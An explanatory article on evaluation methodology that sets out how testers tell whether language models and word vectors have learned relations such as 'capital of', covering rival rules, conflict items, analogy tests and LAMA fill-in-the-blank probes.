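# Testing whether a system has learned a relation from its outputs alone

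## What does it mean to have learned a relation, and what can answers reveal about it?

A relation is a condition that holds or fails to hold between two or more things. For example, "is the capital of" holds between Paris and France, "is a kind of" holds between dog and animal, and "is larger than" holds between seven and three. People who build or check AI systems often want to know whether a system has learned such a relation, and they usually test this by asking it questions and marking the answers. Each question, together with its correct answer, is an item. A different rule, often a cruder one, may produce the same correct answers on some or all of the items. Such a rule is called a rival rule, and most of the skill in testing is in telling it apart from the relation.

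### A relation as a set of pairs

Logicians can write a relation as a set of ordered pairs. The Open Logic Project's *Relations*, a chapter from an open logic textbook, represents "less than" on the natural numbers as the set of every pair ⟨n, m⟩ in which n is smaller than m. Order matters, so the set contains ⟨3, 7⟩ but not ⟨7, 3⟩. The set fully captures the relation, because n is less than m exactly when ⟨n, m⟩ is in it. "Capital of" can be written the same way, as a set containing ⟨France, Paris⟩, ⟨Australia, Canberra⟩ and roughly two hundred other pairs.

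Any set of pairs counts as a relation under this definition, "regardless of how unnatural or contrived it seems". This is useful for testing because rival rules also count as relations. For example, "has as its most famous city" and "has as its capital" are different sets of pairs that overlap heavily, and the tester wants to know which set a system's answers match. But two conditions that hold of exactly the same pairs are the same set, so no answer could distinguish them. The Open Logic Project warns that treating relations as sets is a convenience, not a claim about what relations really are. Testers need to be similarly cautious, because answers show which pairs a system accepts, but any conclusion about how it arrives at them needs further argument.

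A person can know a good deal about the relation "capital of" without fully knowing it. A schoolchild who has memorised a table of countries and capitals knows a list of pairs. Someone else may know only that the first item in each pair is a country and the second is a capital city. Fully knowing the relation includes being able to judge new pairs. For example, a reader who learns that a country has moved its capital can replace the old pair with the new one without being given a new table.

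The score a system can get with partial knowledge depends on the mix of true and false items in the test. Take 195 countries with one capital each. Pairing every country with every capital gives 195 × 195 = 38,025 pairs, of which 195 are true. A system that has learned no capitals can get full marks on a test of only true pairs by accepting every pair, and can score about 99.5% on a random sample of all the pairs by rejecting every one.

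A system could also memorise a list of pairs. No list can hold every pair in "less than", because there are infinitely many, but a complete list of capitals fits on two pages, and a system that memorised it would answer every question about existing countries correctly. Whether that counts as having learned the relation depends partly on what "learned" means. The distinction makes a practical difference only for pairs that are not on the list.

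### What the tester sees

Testing a system from its outputs means choosing the inputs and looking at the answers. The tester does not see the weights (the numbers learned in training) or the activations (the intermediate values the system computes for a particular input). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access. Sometimes the tester also sees how probable the system makes each answer, which is far more informative than a yes or no.

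*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) offers an unusually clean case. The researchers planted flaws in clinical prediction models and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit them. The auditor could make up any inputs and read the model's log-odds, a rescaled probability, but had no access to weights, files or the network. The researchers also checked, for all 32 models, that flawed and clean versions returned answers in the same form, so that only the content of the answers could reveal a flaw.

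A probe task is a question used to test whether a system has certain knowledge, and it requires only the system's answers. Despite the similar name, it differs from a probing classifier, which researchers train to predict some linguistic property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A probing classifier therefore requires access to those representations, and it shows what a second system can extract from them.

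Outside testers can often get only a model's outputs. External evaluators of the most capable models frequently have black-box access and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Two outside groups, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies limit access because deeper access could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. Even answer probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, so Charnock and colleagues class access to them as "grey-box", a step above plain answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

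### Four rules for "capital of"

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions about whether a city is the capital of a country. It may have learned any of four rules. It may have memorised a complete and correct list for real countries, and answer "no" to any pair missing from it. It may accept whichever city it most associates with the country. It may accept any capital with any country. Or it may have learned the relation itself. The last item below comes with a short text about an invented country: "Ostrel, a small inland town, is the capital of Veldria. Most visitors know only the great port of Calder Bay."

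| Item | Correct answer | Memorised list | Most associated city | Any capital, any country | The relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris the capital of France? | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Is Beijing the capital of France? | no | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | no | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Is Ostrel the capital of Veldria? | yes | fail | fail | pass | pass |

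Every rule passes the Paris item, so a correct answer there tells the tester nothing about which rule is at work. Beijing catches the system that checks only for the right kind of city. Sydney catches the one that goes by fame, though it lets "any capital, any country" through, since Sydney is not a national capital. The error is a live one: *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of a small model that, while trying to place the Sydney Opera House, wrote "Sydney, which is the capital". (Sydney is the capital of New South Wales, so a generous marker might let that pass.)

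The memorised list fails on Veldria because it has no entry for it. The text also mentions a port because, if Ostrel were the only town there, it would also be the town most associated with Veldria, and the rule that goes by association would pass. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) includes a related kind of item, in which the system reads that Austria's capital has just changed its name from Vienna to Grytviken and is then asked whether the capital is named Vienna. In that item the memorised pair conflicts with the text, whereas an invented country has no memorised pair.

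The table is based on the principle that an item is evidence for the relation over a rival rule only if the two require different answers. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well language models discover hidden rules, sets out the same logic, following the psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987). A case can prove a guessed rule wrong only if it falls inside the guessed rule and outside the true one, or the reverse.

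Suppose a system that follows either rule slips on one item in twenty. It rejects Sydney with probability 0.95 if it has learned the relation, but with probability 0.05 if it goes by association, because it would then reject Sydney only by a slip. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the relation by 0.95/0.05 = 19. For the Paris item the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even a hundred correct answers to items like it leave the odds unchanged.

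These odds compare only two rules. A system that combines the memorised list with a rule of copying whichever town is next to the word "capital" also passes all four items. The tester can detect this with another text ("Calder Bay was the capital until 1960"), but someone can always devise another combination that passes, so no finite run of correct answers can show by itself that the system has learned the relation.

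### The same test on real models

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, ran a version of this test. They wrote 62 items on the capitals of countries and American states, each with a correct city and an incorrect one. In 42 of them the incorrect city is the most populous in its country or state, as with Springfield and Chicago for Illinois. In the other 20 it is a city that should not tempt anyone, such as Marseilles for France. The models had to continue the sentence "The capital of Illinois is", and the researchers computed

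Δ = log p(correct city) − log p(incorrect city),

using the first word-piece of each name. A positive Δ means that the model made the capital the more probable continuation.

On the 20 easy items, the paper's three example models all favoured the capital. On the other 42, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, favoured the big city, while the much larger Llama-3.1 405B favoured the capital. A tester with only easy items like the Marseilles one would have put these two models in the same class. For Llama, the harder items rule out only the big-city rule. A memorised list would give the same answers, since all 62 pairs are in any atlas.

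Hu and colleagues also ran a variant with both cities in the prompt. This format adds a rival rule, "take the city that comes first", so they averaged the results over both orders of the cities to cancel its effect.

The rival rules in this example were easy to foresee, but others are not, and some have little to do with cities. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report a model that answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech. They then trained models further on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, still gave the original answer 93% of the time when synonyms replaced key words, and just as often when antonyms did. Its score fell from 94% with the original wording to 40% with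 a sentence pattern borrowed from another type of fact. Nonsense sentences produced the original answer only 13% of the time in this experiment, so the Paris example is an extreme case. But the models had clearly learned to rely on the sentence pattern, and a tester who always used the usual wording would have missed it.

Models also find unforeseen rules in abstract puzzles. The puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) show a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the researchers asked models to state the rule behind the change as well as apply it. When the models worked from text, about 30% of the stated rules that fitted the examples were not the rule the puzzle's designer intended. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers,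 describes an odd rule that a model based on the arithmetic of the code numbers used to represent colours. A stated rule is also an output, and may not describe how the system got its answer. However, Mitchell's team found that the stated rules almost always matched the grids the models then produced.

### Artefacts, held-out items and conflict items

An artefact is a pattern that comes from how a test was built and lets a rival rule succeed. For instance, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that classifiers could use text length as a shortcut to the label in fake news and sarcasm datasets.

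Held-out items, which the tester keeps out of the system's training data, are the standard defence against memorised lists, but they do nothing against an artefact of this kind. *When Benchmarks Mislead* points out that if the tester sets aside a random fifth of the collection, as is common, the shortcut is equally present in both parts, so a system that relies on length does well on items it has never seen.

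Detecting that system requires a conflict item, on which the relation and a specific rival rule require different answers. Asking for the capital of Australia is one. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) builds conflict items for robots that act on camera images and language instructions. In the training data, each task tends to appear with some irrelevant visual cue, so a robot can succeed by following the cue and ignoring the command. The test pairs a command for one task with the cue for another. The researchers then count how often the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests, separately from its other failures. Wrong answers to an open question about capitals can be sorted the same way, since "Sydney" as the capital of Australia points to a particular rival rule, such as naming the largest city, while "Perth" does not.

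The aim of all this is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where the property, or construct, is something that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the original form of the idea to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. In that form, scores should agree with other measures of the same property and diverge from measures of different ones. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that a model can succeed without the ability in question, and can fail because the item also demands something else, such as a strict answer format.

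### When the difference matters in use

A substitute rule does no harm as long as the system meets only inputs on which the rule and the relation agree. A travel site that is asked only for the capitals of France, Italy and Japan could use the rule "name the most famous city" for years without error. The rule would fail when a customer asked about Australia, because it would give Sydney instead of Canberra, and a developer can rarely guarantee that no such question will come.

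Competence at the intended task also doesn't offer much protection against learning a shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied AI agents that learned to use tools while an irrelevant cue was present in training. On factual questions, where the tool was web search, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% over 30 training steps. Over the same steps, the agent came to associate the cue with searching, and it carried this association over to mathematics problems. Agents that trained with a Python tool on hard mathematics barely improved and did not form such an association. The shortcut therefore appeared in the agent that improved more, but a comparison of two tools is too small to establish a general rule.

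## How do analogy tests work, and what do their scores measure?

An analogy item has the form "a is to b as c is to what?". For example, "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?" tests "capital of" without naming it. The solver must infer the relation from the first two words and apply it to the third. The SAT, an American college admission test, included items like this until 2005. They became popular in AI research in 2013 as a test of word vectors. Critics of that test worked out in detail where its scores came from, and tests of language models have since had some of the same problems.

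Papers on word vectors usually label the four words a, a*, b and b*. The example pair is a and a* (France, Paris), b is the word in the question (Japan), and b* is the correct answer (Tokyo).

### The offset method

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program assigns to a word after processing a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so "Frenchman", "Spaniard" and "Dane" should have similar lists (example from Schluter, 2018, *The word analogy testing caveat*). If we treat each list as a point in space, the difference between two lists is an arrow, or offset, from one word to the other.

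Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that these offsets seemed to capture relations. The arrow from "man" to "woman", for instance, roughly matched the arrow from "king" to "queen". Their offset method answers an analogy item by taking the arrow from a to a*, placing its tail at b, and looking for the word nearest to its tip. It chooses the word x, other than a, a* and b, that maximises

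cos(x, a* − a + b).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Mikolov's team also released the Google set, which became the standard benchmark. It has 19,544 items covering 14 relations, including capitals, currencies and plurals.

In an analogy test, the tester reads the learned vectors and does arithmetic on them directly, without querying the program that produced them. The test is therefore not a black-box test, and it is behavioural only in that it yields an answer, which the tester marks right or wrong.

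A two-dimensional example shows how that answer can be right even when the vectors don't capture the relation. Let a = (1, 0), a* = (0.9, 0.1), b = (0, 1) and b* = (0.2, 1), and let the vocabulary contain one other word, at (1, 1). The offset a* − a is (−0.1, 0.1), so the query is (−0.1, 1.1). Its cosine is 0.96 with b* and 0.64 with the other word, so b* is chosen and the item counts as correct. But the offset from b to b* is (0.2, 0), and the cosine between the two offsets is −0.71, which means they point 135 degrees apart when they were supposed to be parallel.

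The method gets the item right because b* was close to b from the start. In fact the tester can leave out the offset, or even subtract it instead of adding it, and b* still beats the other word:

| Query | Cosine with b* | Cosine with the other word | Cosine with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b + (a* − a), the offset method | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.996 |
| b alone | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1 |
| b − (a* − a), the wrong direction | 0.996 | 0.78 | 0.994 |

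The last column shows that in the first row, b itself is closer to the query than b* is, and would be the answer if the method didn't exclude it.

### Answers that don't need the example pair

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried these alternatives on real vectors that word2vec, the program from Mikolov's team, had learned from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. One baseline ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. Another ignores only a and returns the word closest to a* and b together. A third moves in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the table. Linzen argued that the offset method's score is evidence of consistent offsets only to the extent that it exceeds these baselines' scores.

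On the main set of vectors, the offset method scored 0.60 overall. The baseline that leaves out a scored 0.31, and the nearest neighbour of b alone scored 0.24, so a good part of the score didn't depend on the relation between a and a*. That part varied widely by category. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 70% of the time, and applying the offset in the wrong direction was correct 45% of the time. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) put the offset method's advantage on plurals at only about ten points. A high score on plurals mostly shows that "bananas" is close to "banana". The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success on those items is better evidence of a learned relation.

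Raw scores can also rank sets of vectors in the wrong order, because the measure that bears on the relation is the lead over the nearest-neighbour baseline. Linzen compared three sets that differed only in how many surrounding words the program used in training. The set with the lowest overall score (0.53, against 0.60 and 0.58) had the largest lead over the baseline (0.42, against 0.36 and 0.33).

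Linzen then let the method return the words in the question. The nearest word to the query was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. Linzen acknowledges that a person would also avoid repeating a word from the question, but here the tester imposes that rule on the vectors. Schluter repeated the check with a different family of vectors, GloVe, and the largest version's accuracy on the Google set fell from 72% to 19%. Schluter also found that scaling all vectors to the same length before testing, a common practice, raised the score. Without scaling, the same vectors reached 65%.

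Linzen also reversed every item. If "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" works because the two offsets match, then "debugging is to debug as screaming is to what?" should work equally well, since both offsets have only changed sign. Accuracy dropped by 0.11 on average, but it fell much further in some categories, from 0.69 to 0.17 for items that went from American cities to their states and from 0.90 to 0.53 for common capitals. Across categories, the change in the offset method's score had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, which suggests that much of the change depended on which words were near b.

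The cities result has other possible causes. Linzen points out that many cities lie in the same state, so the offsets from Chicago to Illinois and from Sacramento to California are unlikely to match exactly. The reversed question is also unfair, because "Illinois is to Chicago as California is to what?" has many reasonable answers and the answer key accepts only one. Neither explanation applies to capitals, because countries and capitals pair one to one.

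Rogers and colleagues studied the same weakness on a larger scale, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each and about 98,000 items. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between b and b* grew. They also kept the question fixed and changed the example pair. With "marry" as b and "remarry" as the correct answer, they used ten example pairs, such as tell and retell, or adjust and readjust. Anyone who understood what "re-" does to a verb would answer "remarry" each time, but only one pair, apply and reapply, led to that answer. The others led to answers such as "marries", "marrying" and "betrothed".

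### Separating three things in one score

These results left open whether the vectors failed to encode relations or encoded them in a way that the test measured badly. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) broke the score into parts to try to find out which.

Write o for the offset a* − a and p for the offset b* − b. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score of the correct answer is the dot product of the query with b*, where the dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Since b* = b + p,

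(b + o) · b* = b · b* + o · p + o · b.

The first term measures how similar b and b* are. The second compares the two offsets, which is what the test is meant to do. The third doesn't involve b*, so it is the same for every candidate. In the two-dimensional case above, the terms are 1, −0.02 and 0.1, which add up to 1.08. Nearly all of that total comes from the similarity of b and b*, and the term for the relation is slightly negative.

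Real vectors are less extreme. Fournier and colleagues computed the terms for all 40 BATS relations. In every relation the offsets were somewhat similar on average, but this similarity was almost always smaller than the similarity within the pair. Rogers and colleagues had suggested that b is so often the nearest word because the offset is usually too small to move the query away from it. Fournier and colleagues questioned this, because the offsets they measured were about as long as the word vectors themselves, unlike the short one in the example. They argue that the offset moves the query far from every word, and that b is still the closest.

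Similar offsets raise a further problem, because they don't have to come from the relation. Suppose that all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another. Every arrow from a country to a capital then points in roughly the same direction, including the arrow from France to Ottawa. Vectors like these would separate countries from capitals without recording which capital belongs to which country. A system that used them would be following the rule "any capital, any country". (Classifiers that judge word pairs can fall into a similar trap by judging only one of the two words.)

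Schluter had made the point with a thought experiment. Programs like word2vec learn to place words with similar contexts together, but that goal doesn't determine how words line up across groups. If someone swapped the vectors for "Dane" and "Frenchman" and left "Danish" and "French" where they are, the average similarity among the words for nationalities wouldn't change, but the analogies would break. Schluter also warned about the popular diagrams in which lines from countries to capitals run parallel. Such a diagram reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and it tends to show parallel lines whenever the two groups of words form separate clusters.

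To measure correct pairing, Fournier and colleagues kept the first word of each pair in place and shuffled the second words within each relation, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. They then compared how parallel the true and shuffled offsets were. Their pairing score, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen similarity between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives averages for word2vec vectors trained on news text.

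| Type of relation | Shared direction, true pairs | Shared direction, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (home, homeless) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (clean, dirty) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For encyclopedic relations, most of the shared direction remains when every pair is wrong. Fournier and colleagues also built sets that paired the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another, and these sets had a stronger shared direction (0.260) than the real relations did. The pairing score of 0.559 is only slightly above chance. It is also an average over ten very different relations, including animal sounds and the colours of things, so it isn't a score for "capital of" alone.

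Fournier and colleagues recommend abandoning the standard analogy test, but they also find that the vectors encode some relations, inflections most clearly. Their comparison of different vectors gives a practical reason for changing the measure. On inflections, Numberbatch, a set of vectors built with the help of a database of general knowledge, scored well below word2vec in the standard test (0.36 against 0.69), although its pairing was more regular, with a score of 0.92 against 0.85.

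A low score on the offset method can also understate what the vectors encode. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method that learned from many example pairs recovered relations that the offset method had missed, so the information must have been in the vectors. Researchers still debate why offsets should be regular at all. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) argues that the main mathematical explanations rest on strong assumptions, including that the four words of an analogy lie in a single plane, which looks unlikely given how far from parallel the offsets are.

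### When an item has several right answers

The offset method returns one word, and the answer key usually accepts only one. This works for plurals but much less well for "trout is to river as lion is to what?", an example from Rogers and colleagues. "Den" would be right if the river is the trout's home, "savanna" would be right if it is the trout's habitat, and "zoo" is arguably right too.

Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, identify three assumptions behind such items. The first is that there is a single answer. If one item says that flu is to nausea as fever is to cough, and another gives light-headedness as the last word, a system that returns one word must get at least one of them wrong. The second is that both pairs stand in the same relation and no other. In "brother is to sister as husband is to wife", the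 second word in each pair is the female counterpart of the first, but a brother and sister are also siblings, and a husband and wife are married. The offset reflects all of these relations at once. The third is that the example pair gives enough information. If the example is an apricot and its stone, and the solver must name a part of a trumpet, both "mouthpiece" and "valves" fit, and the example doesn't show which is wanted.

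They suggest accepting every correct answer, using several example pairs, and recording how high the system ranks the correct answers, even when none comes first. Recording the ranks means the tester no longer needs to exclude the words in the question as possible answers.

People don't score full marks on these items either. Mickus, Calò and colleagues (2023), in *„Mann“ is to “Donna” as「国王」is to « Reine »*, gave small numbers of volunteers English items from BATS and versions in six other languages. Two people with training in linguistics answered every English inflection item correctly but only 63% of the lexicographic ones, such as synonyms and the names of parts. Two people without that training got 93% and 43%. Depending on the language, the two people who answered the same items disagreed on 24% to 46% of them. The figures are rough, since there were only three items per relation,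 but they are enough to show that systems shouldn't be judged against a score of 100%. A system that scored 50% on the lexicographic items might be doing about as well as a person, and some of the answers marked wrong might be good ones missing from the key.

### "Man is to doctor as woman is to what?"

Analogy items that both ruled out an answer and lacked a clear correct one had consequences outside technical papers. Researchers had used analogy items to show that word vectors contain social prejudice, and examples such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" became famous.

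Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual code excludes words in the question, so it could not have returned "doctor". When they removed this restriction, the offset method did return "doctor" for the woman. In another famous item, about programmers, the answer changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". Accuracy on the Google set fell from 0.74 to 0.21 without the restriction, in line with what Linzen had found. The restriction therefore made the vectors look good at grammar, but also more sexist than this test could establish.

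Lifting the restriction doesn't make the item a good test of prejudice, though. The original answer was uninformative because the code excluded the unbiased option, "doctor". The new answer is not much more informative, because the method returns b or a* most of the time when it can, so one would expect "doctor" even from vectors that had learned nothing about doctors and women.

The choice of formula and the vocabulary size also affected the result. A different formula, designed for finding biased pairs, gave "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. The last answer suggests that the item can also be read as being about doctors and their patients. Nissim and colleagues found that the unrestricted method completed "man is to doctor as dog is to" with "veterinarian".

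Nissim and colleagues also describe a paper on racial bias whose researchers had accidentally run their queries the wrong way round. The researchers still found examples to support their hypothesis by picking suitable ones from the list of top answers. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human prejudices, which other methods have shown, but they object to using items with no agreed correct answer and reporting whichever output looks most striking.

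### Verbal analogies for language models

A language model can take an analogy item as ordinary text, so the test can rely only on the model's outputs, with no need for vectors or arithmetic. This avoids the faults specific to the offset method, but the model could still reach the answer without using the example pair.

*BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) is an early study that used 374 items, mostly from old SAT papers, along with easier school exercises and multiple-choice versions of the Google set and BATS. In one SAT item, the solver has to find the pair that best matches "word and language". The correct option is "note and music", and the wrong ones include "tale and story" and "week and year". The researchers turned each option into a sentence ("word is to language as note is to music") and used the model's word probabilities to pick the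 best one.

Ushio and colleagues found that GPT-2 got 57% of the SAT test items right, where guessing would give 20%, but only with a scoring formula they had adjusted on a separate set of items. With the default formula it got 36%, well below the 48% they obtained from the best word vectors. On the full SAT set, the much larger GPT-3 scored 54% without worked examples, slightly less than a statistical method from 2005. All of these systems are long out of date, but Ushio and colleagues also tested a baseline that gives a more lasting result about the items. It ignored the question and chose the option whose two words most often occur near each other in Wikipedia. This baseline scored 23% on the SAT items, close to chance, but 57% on the multiple-choice Google items, where chance was 25%.

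The difference probably comes from the wrong options. SAT writers chose wrong pairs that were related in some other way, as weeks and years are. The researchers generated wrong options for the Google items by recombining words, which gave pairs like Rome and Oslo. A solver can reject a pair like that without knowing the question.

### Do models answer by association?

Young children often answer verbal analogies by association. Given "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to what?", a four-year-old may say "egg", while an older child would say "chicken coop". Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave eight models 872 Dutch analogy items from an online learning site, where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had answered them. Each item had five options, all associated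 with the third word, so picking a related word was not enough to find the answer.

The best models scored around 85%, above the oldest children and close to adults. The researchers then removed the example pair and asked, in effect, "chicken is to what?". The eight models still chose the correct option between 28% and 62% of the time, and a group of adults did so 57% of the time. For each model, Johnson and colleagues then excluded the items it had solved without the example pair and calculated its score on the rest. The table shows five of the models.

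| Model | All items | Without the example pair | Full question, on items it missed without the pair | Twelve-year-olds on the same remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 54% |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association. The 60% in the third column doesn't establish that, because it depends mainly on the items. On more than half of them, the most natural associate of the third word is also the correct answer, so adults do well without the example pair too. As with the question about Paris and France, a correct answer to such an item could come from either association or the relation.

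The fourth column is more informative. The remaining items are conflict items specific to each model, because the model's own first association was wrong on every one of them. A model that always went by association would give the same wrong answers when the example pair was restored, and would fail nearly all of these items. Claude got 80% right. The published figures imply that it got about 90% right on the items it could also solve without the pair, so losing the help of association lowered its score by roughly ten points. Seven-year-olds, by contrast, scored 15% on Claude's remaining items, below the 20% they would get by guessing. They were drawn towards particular wrong options, as one would expect if they went by association.

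Other evidence in the study does point to association. Children and seven of the eight models, all but Claude, did worse when one of the wrong options was strongly associated with the third word. But when a model chose a wrong option, it was usually not the one that most children had chosen. The errors of GPT-4o and Gemini looked somewhat more like those of adults, although only four adults had answered each item. Johnson and colleagues say that answers alone can't show which process the models use.

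Their filter doesn't catch another rival rule, which is to choose an option that is associated with the third word and is the same kind of thing as the second. A stable and a coop are both animal shelters, so this rule gives "coop" without any grasp of which animals live where. It corresponds to Linzen's baseline that ignores a and looks for a word close to both a* and b. To catch it, the tester needs a wrong option that is of the right kind and strongly associated with the third word, such as Sydney in "France is to Paris as Australia is to what?" *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey of the field, also connects the association finding to the old problem with word vectors. Analogies between strings of letters avoid word association, but they have their own difficulties.

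A model that answers a verbal analogy wrongly may still have learned the relation. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined the internal workings of language models and found that they can represent the relation between the first two words and still fail to apply it to the third. When the researchers replaced the example pair in items a model had failed with one from items it had solved, the model's behaviour changed in at most 38.4% of cases. The new pair didn't help in the other cases, which suggests that the model had trouble applying the relation to the third word.

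Newer models do well even when there are no options to choose from. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares analogies that people and models completed in their own words. Each answer was rated on how closely the relation in the second pair matched the relation in the first, so there didn't need to be a single correct answer. GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and three other models received significantly higher average ratings than people did. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models answered "shock", rated 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", was rated 5.62.

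Part of the gap may come from the averaging, which weights each answer by how often it was given, so a few careless people can lower the group's score. But "shock" scored higher than even the best human answer. On opposites, such as "happy is to sad as black is to what?", people and models gave almost identical answers. But "white" is the first word that comes to mind after "black" even without the example pair.

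## What do fill-in-the-blank probes show about a relation?

A fill-in-the-blank probe names the relation in ordinary words and leaves a gap for the answer, as in "The capital of France is ___". The solver doesn't have to infer the relation from an example pair, as an analogy item requires. But a model can fill the gap correctly without using the relation. Most of the evidence for this comes from one benchmark, LAMA, and from language models that are now obsolete. The checks researchers devised for LAMA are still useful because newer tests draw on the same kinds of facts and have some of the same faults.

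### How the probe works

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA (language model analysis) probe. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. The researchers wrote one template for each relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". To make an item, they replaced [X] with a subject and left [Y] blank. The model gave a probability to each of about 21,000 words, and the item counted as correct if the most probable word was the triple's object.

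The main part of LAMA has 34,039 facts in 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database. BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words, did best of the models tested. Its larger version got 32.3% right.

Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact as filling its gap correctly, but they warned that BERT might have learned only which words occur together. The template names the relation, which can help a model fill the gap from word co-occurrence. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*, point out that "capital", "France" and "Paris" may appear together in the training text. They therefore tested models with analogies, which don't name the relation. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, was tested on whether it preferred a true pair to one with a wrong partner of the right kind, such as France with Rome. It preferred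 the true pair 75% of the time on encyclopedic relations, where guessing would give 50%.

### Answering with the commonest object

Petroni and colleagues also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation. It got 22.0%, about two thirds of BERT's score, because the answers are unevenly distributed. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) note in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that "French" is the answer to 60% of the items on native languages, and "Antarctica" to 72% of those on continents.

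| Type of relation | Example | Commonest object | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 1.8% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | shares a border with | 22.0% | 24.3% |

As with Linzen's baselines for word vectors, BERT's lead over the baseline is more informative than its raw score. Giving the same answer every time would almost always fail for capitals, so BERT's 74.5% rules out that strategy, but not the rule "name the biggest city". For many-to-many relations, BERT barely beat a system that didn't use the subject.

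In a specialised field, a baseline that guesses the most common objects can even outperform the model. In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) built a similar probe from 49,000 biomedical facts. On the facts from UMLS, a large medical database, their best model got 8.25% right, while the baseline got 9.67%. When asked which protein a chemical makes more active, the model gave ESR1 as its first answer for all four chemicals shown in the paper.

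### Guessing from the subject's name

Even when a model uses the subject, it may be relying only on the subject's name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. It answered "French" for Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez. The two wrong answers suggest that BERT got the correct one from the name "Jean".

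To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed items with helpful names and called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". Their first filter deleted every item whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Apple Watch is produced by Apple". This removed 12% of all items and 81% of those on manufacturers. The second filter used people's names. For Jean Marais, they prompted BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, did the same for "Marais", and deleted the item if "French" was among the top three answers to either prompt. This filter removed more than half of the native-language items.

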